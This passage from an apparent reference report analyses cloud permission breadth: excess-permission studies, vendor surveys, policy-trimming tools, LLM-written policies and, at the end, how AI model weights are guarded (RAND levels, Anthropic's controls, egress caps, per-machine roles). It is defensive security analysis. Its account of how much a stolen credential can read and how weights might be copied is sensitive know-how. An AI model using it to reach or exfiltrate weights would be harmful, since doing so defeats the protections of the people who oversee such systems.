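In 699 of the applications, developers had written one policy for all the functions. These applications averaged 739 permissions, compared with 23 in the 52 applications that had only separate policies for each function. The researchers' ratio of granted to needed permissions was 95.94 for the shared policies and 3.60 for the separate ones.

Some of this gap probably comes from differences between developers rather than from sharing policies. Developers who write a separate policy for each function are also less likely to use wildcards. But sharing a policy is itself a problem, because the policy must allow everything that any of the functions needs.

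One code-sharing website in the sample has ten functions, but only one uses S3, and only to save uploaded images. The shared policy lets all ten perform every S3 action on the image bucket. A thief who broke into the function that displays the home page, which makes no AWS calls, could read or delete every image. With separate policies, no function's credentials would let a thief read the bucket.

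Other excess permissions have little to do with reading data. In a restaurant ordering application, 517 of the 570 permissions, again added up across functions, came from a single wildcard for CodeDeploy, an AWS service for releasing new versions of software. The functions never use CodeDeploy. Removing the wildcard would cut the permission count by about 90% without reducing access to customer records.

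Yeboah-Duako and Datta also found permissions that allow privilege escalation in 93 applications, only 19 of which needed them. They give this as 18.8 percent of applications, but 93 is 11.8 percent of 789.

### Counting actions misses most of the reach

PrivLess measures excess permissions by counting actions, so it can miss the mistake that matters most for data theft. A function that needs to read one bucket but can read every bucket in the account has no excess by this count, because reading is a single action and the function needs it.

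In a separate count of resource wildcards, 354 of the 789 applications (45 percent) had at least one rule covering every resource. Seven of these also had a rule allowing every action on every resource, so one stolen credential would give a thief control of the whole account.

The other 347 were not necessarily as exposed. Some AWS actions do not apply to a particular resource, so a policy can allow them only by listing the resource as an asterisk. The code-sharing website has a rule covering all resources, but that rule is for an image recognition service, and the website's S3 rule names one bucket. The number of applications that could read every bucket or table in their account is therefore below 354, but the researchers do not report it.

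They also report that 79.8 percent of applications used some kind of wildcard in their resources. This figure is a poor measure of reach because it includes wildcards that cover only the files in one bucket or folder, like the one in the "invoices" policy near the start of this reference.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta write that a resource wildcard was the "exact pattern" behind the Capital One theft, although the bank's policy remains unpublished.

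### What public code can show about a bank

Public code shows how developers write permissions when nobody imposes rules on them. Other researchers can repeat a count of public code, which they cannot do with a security company's private data. These habits may also spread, since developers copy public examples into their employers' systems. One of the five applications the researchers examined closely is a starter template meant for copying, and another is a Twitter clone.

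These examples also show the limits of the sample. Many such projects may never have held anyone's data, and if an application is alone in its AWS account, a rule covering every bucket covers only that application's buckets. The same rule would be far more dangerous at a bank, whose accounts may hold thousands of applications and decades of records. But a bank may also have staff who review policies, and organisation-wide rules that override them. PrivLess cannot detect those rules, or policies attached to the buckets themselves.

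The sample is even less informative about an AI company's model weights. The identities that read weights are probably training systems, servers that run the model and researchers' logins, rather than small web functions. A study of Lambda applications suggests that engineers at an AI company may also use wildcard permissions when they are in a hurry, but it cannot show how many identities can read the weights.

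### Counts from companies' live accounts

Security companies can examine accounts with real data in them, because customers connect the accounts to their products. They also profit from alarming results. Palo Alto Networks, Sysdig, Tenable and Datadog all sell software that helps customers find excess permissions. The main counts come from Unit 42's *IAM Your Defense Against Cloud Threats*, by a research team at Palo Alto Networks, from Sysdig, from Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), and from several years of surveys by Datadog, most recently Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). They measured quite different things:

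| Company and year | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 42, 2022 | Identities with permissions unused for 60 days or more | 99% |
| Sysdig, 2024 | Granted permissions that anyone used | 2% |
| Datadog, 2024 | Outside companies' connections that could read all data in an account or take it over | 10% |
| Tenable, 2026 | Organisations where an outside account could take on critical excess permissions | 53% |
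| Datadog, 2026 | Organisations running servers in the account that manages all their others | 14% |

The best-known figure, that 99 percent of cloud identities have excessive permissions, is older than it often looks. It comes from a Unit 42 study of more than 680,000 identities at 200 organisations, which Security Boulevard's *Palo Alto Networks Report Reveals Cloud Security Challenges* (2022) covered in April of that year. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) repeats the figure without a date, among findings from 2025. It also describes the excessive permissions as "some unused for 60 days or more", whereas the original study defined excessive permissions as those unused for 60 days.

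Some unused permissions are still needed, since some jobs run only once a year. Unit 42's measure also treats an identity with one unused permission the same as an identity with two thousand. Few identities are likely to pass, especially when companies use cloud providers' ready-made policies. Unit 42 found that AWS's ready-made policies granted 2,320 permissions on average, compared with 491 for the reusable policies customers wrote.

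Sysdig's 2 percent figure has the same weakness as the means in the PrivLess study. It is a share of all permissions granted, so a few identities with very broad wildcards can lower it. Sysdig had reported 90 percent of permissions unused a year earlier and called the change a worsening trend. But if cloud providers add actions that existing wildcards match, the unused share rises even if no customer changes a policy.

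Tenable's newer figures are harder to interpret because the company describes them inconsistently. A Tenable marketing manager told Information Security Buzz that 52 percent of organisations had "non-human identities", meaning programs and machines, with critical excess permissions. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* gives 52 percent as the share of the identities themselves. If every company had a thousand non-human identities, and half the companies had one with critical excess permissions, the first measure would be 50 percent and the second 0.05 percent.

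Tenable also found that 18 percent of organisations had roles that AWS's AI services could assume and that had high or critical excess permissions. An organisation with one such role again counts the same as one with hundreds.

Only Datadog's 2024 figure on outside companies comes close to measuring reach. It would include a supplier like Anodot if a customer had let Anodot's tokens read everything in an AWS account. But Datadog counted connections that could read all the data together with those that could take over the account, and did not report how much data the accounts contained.

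Datadog's November 2026 survey of thousands of its customers found that 14 percent of organisations, up from 9 percent in 2025, ran servers in their management account, the AWS account that controls their other accounts. A thief who takes over a server there may be able to reach the whole organisation, depending on the server's role. The survey does not include a new count of overprivileged roles.

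Datadog also found that 55 percent of organisations used "data perimeters", up from 40 percent. These are policy conditions that limit where a request can come from. They might have stopped Capital One's intruder from using the firewall's credential on another computer. But Datadog counted an organisation if any of the policies it examined contained a suitable condition, so protecting one bucket out of 700 would be enough to count. Only 2.3 percent used an organisation-wide policy that can limit all of a company's identities.

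The number of permissions an identity has is a poor guide to what a thief could do with it, because some permissions allow privilege escalation. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) gives the example of a ready-made AWS policy for buying software on Amazon's marketplace. A thief can use this policy to start a server with a more powerful role and become an administrator of the account.

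### What investigators of real thefts counted

Companies that respond to break-ins know which identities thieves used. Google Cloud analysed cases that Google-owned Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025. Thieves got in through an identity problem in 83 percent of incidents involving major cloud platforms and online business software. They targeted data in 73 percent of cloud-related incidents, made up of 45 percent in which they took data without an immediate demand for money and 28 percent with signs of extortion.

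Stolen credentials and abuse of a trusted outside company's access each accounted for 21 percent of cases. Thieves tricked people over the phone in 17 percent and by email in 12 percent. These figures cover how thieves got a working identity, but not what that identity could read.

The 83 percent applies to incidents serious enough for someone to call in Mandiant. In the same report, Google Cloud published separate figures for break-ins to its own customers' systems, where software flaws came first at 44.5 percent, ahead of weak or missing credentials at 27.2 percent. Many of those intruders were looking for computers to mine cryptocurrency on, so the two sets of figures probably describe different kinds of crime. Datadog later quoted the 44.5 percent as a figure for the first half of 2026, which is the name of the report's edition, but the data come from the second half of 2025.

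Palo Alto Networks reports that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90 percent of more than 750 major incidents it handled in 2025. This measure is broader than Google Cloud's because it includes what intruders did after getting in. Palo Alto Networks' figure for entry alone is 65 percent. In *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers*, Coker (2026) reported in August that the shift towards attacks on identities was continuing.

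Palo Alto Networks also found that in the fastest 25% of its cases, intruders began taking data out within 1.2 hours, compared with 4.8 hours a year earlier. Companies therefore have less time to notice a theft and stop it. This makes it more important to limit what a stolen identity can read, since that limit applies from the start of the intrusion.

The same report describes how thieves reached a company's Salesforce customer records through a sales tool the company used. The company later found nearly 100 other outside services connected to Salesforce, many of them dormant, unmonitored or set up by people who had left. Any of them could have become another way in, but Palo Alto Networks does not say how much each could read.

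### The missing link between breadth and loss

None of these studies or incident reports compares how much a stolen identity could read with how much the thieves took. Palo Alto Networks writes that gaps in identity security commonly turn a small intrusion into a serious one, and cites the 99 percent figure as support. But if nearly every identity has excess permissions, so do nearly all those involved in minor thefts, and having them cannot explain why some losses are large and others small.

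A study that could explain it would need several facts about each theft:

- the stolen identity's reach at the time;
- what it needed to read for its work;
- what the thieves copied;
- how much data the organisation held in total;
- how long the thieves had before someone stopped them.

With the first three, an investigator could calculate how much of a loss came from excess permission:

share of loss from excess = stolen data the identity did not need ÷ all stolen data

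Suppose a login can read 100 million records but needs only 2 million. If a thief copies 50 million, including the 2 million the login needs, then the login did not need 48 million of the stolen records, or 96 percent. That share would be close to 100 percent for Capital One if the firewall did not need to read credit card applications, and it could be almost any value for AT&T.

The same facts, collected across many thefts, would show how losses grow with the amount of data an identity can read, which companies now have to guess. If thieves usually copy a fixed share of what they can read, cutting an identity's access to a tenth cuts the loss to a tenth. If they usually stop after the first few million valuable records, the same cut may not reduce the loss at all for an identity that can read billions.

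The study would have to include cases in which an intruder got a working credential but took little or no data. Investigators rarely hear about these cases, but a sample of only large thefts would leave out those in which narrow permissions limited the loss. The study would also have to compare organisations with similar amounts of data, because large companies probably have both more forgotten permissions and more data to lose.

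The Snowflake thefts would be a good place to start, because the same group used similar methods against many customers of one platform. For each stolen login, an investigator would need the customer's record of what that login was permitted to do and a log of the queries the thieves ran. Ideally, some of the logins would come from the same customer. Mandiant and Snowflake may have seen many of these records during their investigation, but victims facing lawsuits have good reason to keep them private.

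A company can measure part of an identity's blast radius before a theft. It can pick identities at random, give a tester each one's credential, and record how much data the tester can read and how much of that data the identity's work requires. Repeating the test at a hundred companies would show how this access varies in practice, but not how much of the data a real thief would choose to take.

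## Tests of tools that remove excess permissions

A tool that trims permissions can leave one that nobody needs, which a thief may later use, or remove one that somebody does need, which stops their work. A test has to measure both errors, because a tool could avoid the first by removing every permission and the second by removing none.

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an example of the first error. In 2023 Microsoft researchers attached a token to a download link. The token should have covered a single dataset, but it gave full control of an internal storage account and exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data.

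Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, express the two errors as rates:

needed requests allowed = requests users made that the policy allows ÷ all requests users made

excess granted = unused permissions the policy grants ÷ all unused permissions

A perfect policy scores 100 percent on the first measure and 0 percent on the second. "Needed" means only that someone used the permission during the test period. A permission for a yearly job therefore counts as excess if the job doesn't run in that period, and any permission a thief used in that period would count as needed.

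How much of each error to accept depends on what the errors cost. Let q be the chance that someone will need a permission in the next year, C the cost of the interruption if it is missing, p the chance that a thief steals the credential, and V the extra harm the thief could do with the permission. Removing it pays if

q × C < p × V

Suppose removing a permission has a 5 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and leaving it in place has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 million loss. The expected cost is $5,000 for removing it and $500,000 for leaving it. If the permission only opens a public price list, the potential loss from leaving it is close to zero, and removing it gains almost nothing. Most tools treat all permissions alike, so the administrator has to make this judgement.

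### Learning permissions from logs

Sanders and Yue obtained 16 months of AWS logs from a software company, containing 4.7 million events from 38 users. The company had an "allow all" policy, so the logs showed what people did when no permission stood in their way. The researchers' program built a new policy in five steps:

1. It took the logs for an observation period, usually 30 days. Each event included details such as the user, the action and the user's location.
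2. It found combinations of details that often occurred together.
3. It treated each combination as a possible rule, and scored the rule on how many logged events it would allow and how many unused permissions it would add.
4. It added the best rule to the policy and repeated the search for events that no rule covered yet.
5. It tested the policy on the requests that users made in the following period.

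For comparison, they tested a simple method that grants the permissions people used during the observation period. With 30 days of logs, the new program correctly allowed more requests than the simple method did with 120 days. It also left less excess permission than the simple method did with three days of logs.

The new program still granted many unused permissions. At one fairly strict setting, it granted 5 percent of the permissions that went unused. Sanders and Yue counted 510 million possible combinations of user, action and circumstances, so 5 percent is about 25 million. Many of these are the same permission under different circumstances, such as another location, and the count does not measure how much data they give access to.

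People's actions are hard to predict from a month of logs. The average active user performed about 63 different actions in the last month of the study, but 168 over the whole 16 months. Sanders and Yue left programs out of their test because programs behaved so consistently that policies built from the logs alone had few errors of either kind. They publish no figures for this, but it suggests that excess permissions should be much easier to remove from a firewall's role than from an analyst's login.

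Logs do not include requests that a program has not yet made, such as those it makes only when something fails. PrivLess, the program that Yeboah-Duako and Datta used to count excess permissions, analyzes the source code instead. If a function opens particular files in a folder, PrivLess lets it open everything there, deliberately leaving some excess permissions so that the function keeps working when new files arrive.

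### Narrowing an existing policy

AWS sells a service that lists the permissions each role has not used within a period the customer chooses. It can also draft a new policy from a role's logs. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends running these checks regularly, but warns that the drafted policy may be too strict.

Other tools edit the customer's own policy. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes one for AWS policies. It matches each logged request to the first statement that allows it, then narrows each statement to the narrowest pattern that covers all its matching requests. It keeps the statement's original form so that an administrator can still read it, and it deletes statements that match no requests.

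In their example, teaching assistants can read every file in a course's bucket, "plclass". The logs show them opening files in several folders under "fall", so the tool changes "plclass/\*" to "plclass/fall/\*". The instructor also wanted to stop assistants from opening the work of groups they do not teach, but the new pattern still allows this because it covers every group in the fall term. A single pattern that covers several folders usually covers neighbouring folders too.

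D'Antoni et al. tested the tool on 11 roles from AWS accounts that colleagues had volunteered, using three months of logs from 2023. It removed an average of 76 percent of each role's actions. They report that the smallest reduction was 50 percent, but one role went from seven actions to four, a reduction of 43 percent. The tool also narrowed or removed 88 percent of the resource entries. That figure counts every entry that changed, however slightly, so it does not measure how much less data the roles could read.

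To measure the second error, they built policies from the first part of each log and checked them against the whole log. Six of the 11 policies allowed every request when built from the first 5 percent of the log, and all 11 did when built from the first half. In the worst result they describe, a role's policy built from the first 10 percent allowed only 62 percent of all requests. That total includes the requests used to build the policy, so it refused about 42 percent of the later ones. Where a policy needed more of the log, the log began with requests to set up storage or write data, and the work changed afterwards.

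These results are encouraging for routine work, but three months of logs miss most jobs that run once a year. D'Antoni and colleagues also say the accounts were used for development, where a refused request probably does less harm than in a bank's live systems.

A second version of the tool starts from AWS's list of unused permissions and adds a statement denying them. At first, it denied every action for all six roles tested, because the unused actions came from different AWS services and had such different names that only an asterisk matched them all. After the researchers let it list actions separately, it cut the number of allowed actions by an average of 57 percent. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) also leaves existing policies unchanged and adds a restricting one, to avoid introducing mistakes into complicated rules. An administrator can undo the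 change by deleting the added policy.

### Adding a condition the policy never had

Both versions of D'Antoni's tool can only tighten details already in the policy. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter* (Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can add new conditions. It works on Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed.

Suppose a conference lets its reviewers read any submitted paper, but the log shows each reviewer opening only papers in their own field. Restricter picks a few requests that the rule allows but nobody has made, such as a networking expert opening a paper on passwords. It then uses a solver to look for a condition that blocks at least one of these requests and still allows everything in the log. The condition could be that the reviewer's field must match the paper's field. Restricter adds the condition to the rule and repeats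 the process until the solver has failed a set number of times.

Wu and colleagues wrote strict policies for a conference and a classroom system, removed conditions from some of the rules, and checked whether Restricter put them back. They report success with six of eight rules in their introduction, but in their results section they report success with all the classroom rules and two of the five conference rules, which would make five of eight. For the other rules, Restricter still removed some of the excess, and it usually did better with fuller logs. Wu and colleagues generated all the logs with a program, because companies rarely share real ones. Real logs contain mistakes and intrusions, and the researchers intend administrators to check each proposed rule before using it.

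### Language models that write policies

A language model can write a policy from a description or an application's code, without logs. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) reports an early test in which GPT-4 wrote policies from 100 lists of requests to allow or refuse. The policies handled 83.82 percent of the requests correctly on average. But each list had 30 to 150 requests to allow and only 5 to 20 to refuse, so a policy that allowed everything would have scored about 88 percent on a list at the midpoint of both ranges.

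GPT-4 often wrote policies that were too broad when it was given loose descriptions in English. It was more precise when a software engineer wrote the description in a strict format, but that meant the engineer did much of the work.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested several later models on 587 AWS policies. Each model explained a policy in English and then, in a fresh session, rebuilt the policy from its own explanation. Most of the models that reason before answering produced an equivalent policy 86 to 94 percent of the time, though one did so only 36 percent of the time. They did much worse at predicting whether a policy would allow particular requests, getting 59 to 68 percent right on a test where guessing would get 50. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

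Mostofa and colleagues tested newer models on 228 public software projects that use the policy languages Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote policies from each project's code, comments and documentation, without seeing the developers' own policy. Two other models wrote test requests from the same material and marked each one "allow" or "deny".

| Language | Policies that passed the language's own checks | Test requests decided as expected |
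| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% |

Two people reviewed 390 of the test requests and judged more than 90 percent correct in each language. Writing and testing a policy took about five minutes and cost between $0.55 and $1.57 per project.

The agreement figures combine the two errors. A Rego policy that decides 20 percent of requests wrongly might refuse requests it should allow, which users would report, or allow requests it should refuse, which they probably would not. In one photo-sharing project, the developers' policy let a single named user view an album of public photos, while the generated policies let any logged-in user view it. Mostofa and colleagues describe this as a useful generalisation. That is probably true for public photos, but letting any logged-in user view a folder of payroll records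 would be a serious mistake.

### Why engineers grant too much

D'Antoni and colleagues suggest several reasons why engineers write broad policies. Broad permissions let developers work quickly early in a project. Later, developers may not know exactly what their application needs or may not fully understand the policy language, and tightening a policy takes time and expertise. These reasons are plausible, but they come from people who build trimming tools at AWS, not from a survey of engineers. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* adds that administrators put users into groups to keep the number of policies manageable, which gives each user access to everything their group can open.

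Incentives probably matter as well. An engineer who removes a permission that a program needs may cause an outage the same day, and colleagues will know who did it, but one who leaves an unneeded permission in place will usually never hear about it. In the formula above, the engineer bears much of C, while the company and its customers bear nearly all of V, so choices that make sense for each engineer can add up to a bad result for the company.

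Reviewing policies is also difficult. In a user study by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, people reading raw AWS policies answered only 39 percent of questions correctly on the hardest part of a task about the effects of policy changes. Accuracy rose to 93 percent with a tool that works out exactly which requests a policy allows and uses a language model to shorten the description. The tool discards the shortened version if it differs too much from the exact one. If most administrators do as badly without such help, asking them to approve every trimmed policy gives little protection against either error.

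### What trimming would have done to the firewall role

Capital One's firewall role belonged to a program, so it should have been one of the easy cases. The bank said the role did not normally list its buckets. If "normally" means the role had not done so for months, a rule that removes any permission unused for 90 days would have removed the listing permission before the theft, but the role could still have read the same files.

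The result would have been different if the rule had started after the theft began. The intruder listed the buckets on 22 March and 21 April, so a 90-day rule would have counted the permission as in use until about 20 July, three days after the bank received the warning email. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, which is reasonable for a trial run but less reasonable for a system that has been online for years.

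The published record of access to the stolen file starts on 1 January 2019, 80 days before the intruder copied it. The file would have counted as unused under a 60-day rule, but the record is too short to test a 90-day rule. Both rules require the company to log reads of individual files. Capital One evidently did, since it could tell the FBI when the role had opened the stolen file.

In practice, few companies would set permissions file by file. AWS's service reports unused actions, and reading a file is the same action in every bucket. If the firewall ever opened a file of its own, the service would count the action as used. Suppose the role had a wildcard covering all 700 buckets. The result would then depend on what the firewall normally read:

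| Files the firewall normally read | After removing unused actions | After narrowing to one pattern, as D'Antoni's tool does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No buckets readable | No buckets readable |
| Files in one bucket | All 700 readable | At most that bucket readable |
| Files in two buckets with unrelated names | All 700 readable | Possibly all 700 readable |

The last row shows the same problem that made the second version of the tool deny everything. If the firewall read from "waf-logs" and "filter-config", the only pattern covering both names might be the original asterisk. An administrator could avoid this by listing the two buckets separately.

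The court record is also consistent with the access having come from policies on the buckets themselves. None of this would help in that case, because AWS's service looks for unused permissions in the policies attached to the role and would miss access granted by a bucket policy.

### Logins that need whole tables

If an analyst queries the customer table every morning, a tool that uses logs to find unused permissions would keep the analyst's permission to read it. A thief with the analyst's login could still copy the whole table.

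An analyst may not need to see everything a query reads. Counting customers by city means reading every row, but the answer is a short list of numbers. The company could create a view, which is a saved query, that returns only those counts, and let the analyst use it without permission to read the table itself. A thief with the analyst's access would then get the counts but no customer records. This is less flexible, because someone has to build a new view whenever the analyst has a new question.

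If the analyst does need individual records, a row filter can limit which ones the login can read. Suppose a table holds records on 100 million customers, split equally among 20 regions, and the analyst works on one region. A row filter would cut the login's access to 5 million customers. It would not reduce access for a head office analyst who covers all 20 regions.

Restricter's method might find such filters, since "the analyst's region must match the customer's region" has the same form as its rule about reviewers and papers. But it would need a log of which records each analyst used, and a query log may show only that someone queried the table.

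Row filters also make the second error harder to notice. A program that lacks permission to read a table gets an error message, but a query on a table with a badly set filter still runs and returns too few rows. The analyst may then report sales for 19 regions as the company's total. Someone also has to update the filters whenever staff change jobs.

Masking a column has little effect on an analyst who never uses it. But if the analyst matches customers across two tables by phone number, replacing every number with asterisks would make that impossible. Tokenising the numbers would still allow the match, as long as each number always gets the same stand-in. AT&T's call records would have been less useful to thieves in this form, because online phone directories don't list the stand-ins. However, someone who knew when and how often two people had called each other might still recognise them.

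Time-limited grants limit when a login can read data, but not how much it can read. If an analyst can open a table only on Mondays, a thief who tries the login at a random moment has a one in seven chance of success, but the thief can also wait until Monday. AT&T's thieves were copying data from 14 to 25 April 2024, so access on any one day of the week would have let them in at least once.

Requiring a colleague to approve each grant gives stronger protection, because a stolen login alone cannot open the table. But it slows the analyst down, and colleagues who get many requests may start approving them without looking. A program that produces a report at three in the morning cannot wait for approval, so it needs either permanent access or access on a fixed schedule, which a thief could learn.

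## Limiting how much model weight data one identity can read

Evidence about who can read AI model weights consists mostly of experts' recommendations and companies' statements about themselves. There are few public tests, and AI companies have good reason not to publish the policies that protect their most valuable files. But one important limit on what permissions can achieve follows from how models run, so it doesn't depend on trusting either source. A service that answers users' questions has to load the whole model, so some set of identities must be able to read all of it.

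### RAND's limits on people and copies

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. RAND, a US research organisation, based the levels on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, not on trials. Fourteen of the experts worked for leading AI companies, so they knew how the work is done but would also have to follow any rule that slowed it down.

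| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who can get at the weights | Where copies may exist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Groups of employees with a reason to | Mostly with ordinary cloud providers |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | On internal servers that meet the rules, but not on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal groups and the company's own staff | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | In a few centrally managed places |
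| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | As in level 3, but only through specialised hardware | In physically separate systems with a cap on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody working alone | On an isolated network, or in tamper-proof devices that cannot output the weights |

RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible.

RAND limits headcount starting at level 3, where it begins to treat employees as possible thieves. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Nobody keeps access permanently, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy.

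RAND gives no calculation for these caps, and its experts disagreed strongly about them, so they are best read as a rough compromise. Some experts said weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of authorized people to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

Unlike an ordinary permission, the limit on outgoing data lets a researcher's code read everything but controls how much can leave. RAND suggests keeping the total below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. It also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte (GB) a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. These figures conflict for a model of 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB. One percent is 10 GB a year, but a single researcher using the full quota would take out 12 GB a year, and all 50 accounts could take out 600 GB.

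A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND warns that a model can work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight. If the company stores 8 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy of this model would be 500 GB. Under the quota, someone with one stolen account would need about 42 years to take that much, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months.

At level 4, RAND extends the cap to every connection, including the one that carries answers to users. It suggests a yearly limit of 5 percent of the size of the weights, or 50 GB for a 1 TB model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, estimated that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of text a day, or 12.5 GB. A service with that output would reach the yearly limit in four days. To stay under it, the company would have to split the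 service across more than 90 separately capped systems, each with its own copy of the weights. RAND acknowledges that the threshold needs more research.

A later list of controls from RAND makes similar recommendations but gives no headcounts. It recommends role-based access, encryption, isolated storage and a central inventory of models in use, since nobody can restrict access to a copy they have forgotten. It also recommends regular backups, but these increase exposure because each backup is another copy, and the program that makes it may be another identity that can read the model.

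*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques that developers use to build models. Its main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people or systems have all of it. This is harder for techniques than for weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a technique may be in code, documents and researchers' heads, and a cap on outgoing data does little to protect an idea that someone can explain in a conversation. Someone who gets the weights can also learn some of the techniques behind them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting the weights as a precondition for protecting the techniques.

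### What Anthropic says it does

In October 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a non-binding plan to end permanent, high-privilege access to model weights (Anthropic, 2026). Employees requesting access would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. They would then get temporary access with only the permissions they needed. Anthropic also planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and to divide access by type of asset to "limit blast radius from attacks".

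In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its protections for weights included two-person approval and limits on the rate of outgoing data. Its February 2026 risk report gives a list of ten controls. According to Anthropic, these include the following:

- a second employee must approve requests for access to weights;
- privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour;
- sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even with a valid credential;
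- cloud rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.

The network rule doesn't reduce what a stolen credential can read, but it forces a thief to work from inside the company's network.

Anthropic listed the same ten controls in its next risk report, in August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its security parts, notes that the company redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. Two-person approval could therefore have exceptions that outsiders don't know about.

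The ten controls do not include a limit on the number of people with access, or separate permissions for each model. Anthropic may have both, since it redacted part of its description of the approval rule. Nevo said in August 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs that took security most seriously. Anthropic published its plan for temporary access after that, so its number may have fallen.

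Anthropic also limits which thieves its standard covers. In May 2025 it excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which its February 2026 report defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so it includes any researcher who can request access. The standard therefore does not promise protection against the employees whose identities are likely to have the greatest reach, though it still covers an ordinary criminal who steals one of their logins.

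Outsiders have published little that would confirm these statements. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined part of the February report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument. However, that part is about AI systems doing research, not about protecting weights. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with the power to request an outside review of the August report had not done so.

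### Why half a model is not half a loss

A thief who copies only half of a model's weights usually can't run the model, whereas a thief who copies half of a customer table gets usable records for half of the customers. A model produces each word of an answer by turning the user's text into numbers and passing them through many layers of weights. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the calculation fails if half of the weights are missing.

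The service that runs the model therefore needs all of it. If M is the full set of weights and the service runs on n machines, then

Reach(1) ∪ Reach(2) ∪ … ∪ Reach(n) ⊇ M

The symbol ⊇ means that the combined set on the left contains everything in M. An administrator who applies least privilege can remove anything from that set except M, so the combined reach of the service always includes at least one model.

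Row filters and tokenised columns can limit what an analyst sees in a table without breaking their query, but a service can't run a model if part of the model is hidden from it.

A thief who loses access halfway through copying a model may have nothing of use, so a late alarm is more useful for protecting model weights than for protecting customer records. If AT&T had cut off its thieves halfway, they would still have had about 25 billion usable call and text records.

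This advantage is smaller if thieves can use a partial copy of a model, which RAND warns may be possible. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send different inputs through different parts of the network. RAND thinks that stealing part of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to get dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its stored size. On that assumption, a thief might need only 100 GB of a 1 TB model.

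### Forty checkpoints, one model or an eighth of one

Suppose a developer has trained a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, a copy takes up 1 TB. The developer keeps 40 checkpoints of this size in one bucket, and runs one of them on eight machines that each load an eighth. The reach of a single stolen credential depends on how the administrator sets up the roles:

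| What the role can read | Reach of one credential | What a thief could run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 checkpoints | 40 TB | Any of the 40 |
| One model | 1 TB | That model |
| One machine's share, with a separate role for each machine | 125 GB | Probably nothing |
| All eight shares, with one role for all the machines | 1 TB | That model |

The first two arrangements differ by one pattern in the policy. A role that can read "weights/\*" can read every checkpoint in the bucket, while a role limited to "weights/model-a/\*" can read only one model.

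Eight machines that run the same program may well share a role, because that is the simplest way to set them up. Each machine then loads only 125 GB of the weights, but its credential can read all 1 TB. A thief could steal a credential for the whole model from any of the eight machines.

If each machine has its own role, a thief needs eight credentials instead of one, unless a single flaw exposes them all. The program that replaces failed machines must be able to assign any of the eight roles, and if it can also assume them, it can read 1 TB.

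The benefit shrinks further as the service grows. Suppose the developer runs 100 copies of the model on 800 machines, and each machine's credential has an independent 1 percent chance of theft per year. A hundred machines hold each of the eight shares, so the chance that thieves get at least one credential for a given share is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The chance that they get all eight shares is 0.63⁸, or about 2.6 percent. With only one group of eight machines, it would be one in 10 quadrillion. Separate roles are still far better than a shared one, because with a shared role any stolen credential could read the whole model, and the theft of at least one would be almost certain.

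How useful one machine's share is to a thief also depends on how the developer divides the model. If every machine holds a slice of every layer, one machine's 125 GB is probably useless alone. If the model is a mixture of eight experts and each machine holds one expert plus the layers all the experts share, a thief might be able to run a weaker version of the model from one machine's share. Nevo suggested that an eighth of such a model could be very useful for specific purposes.

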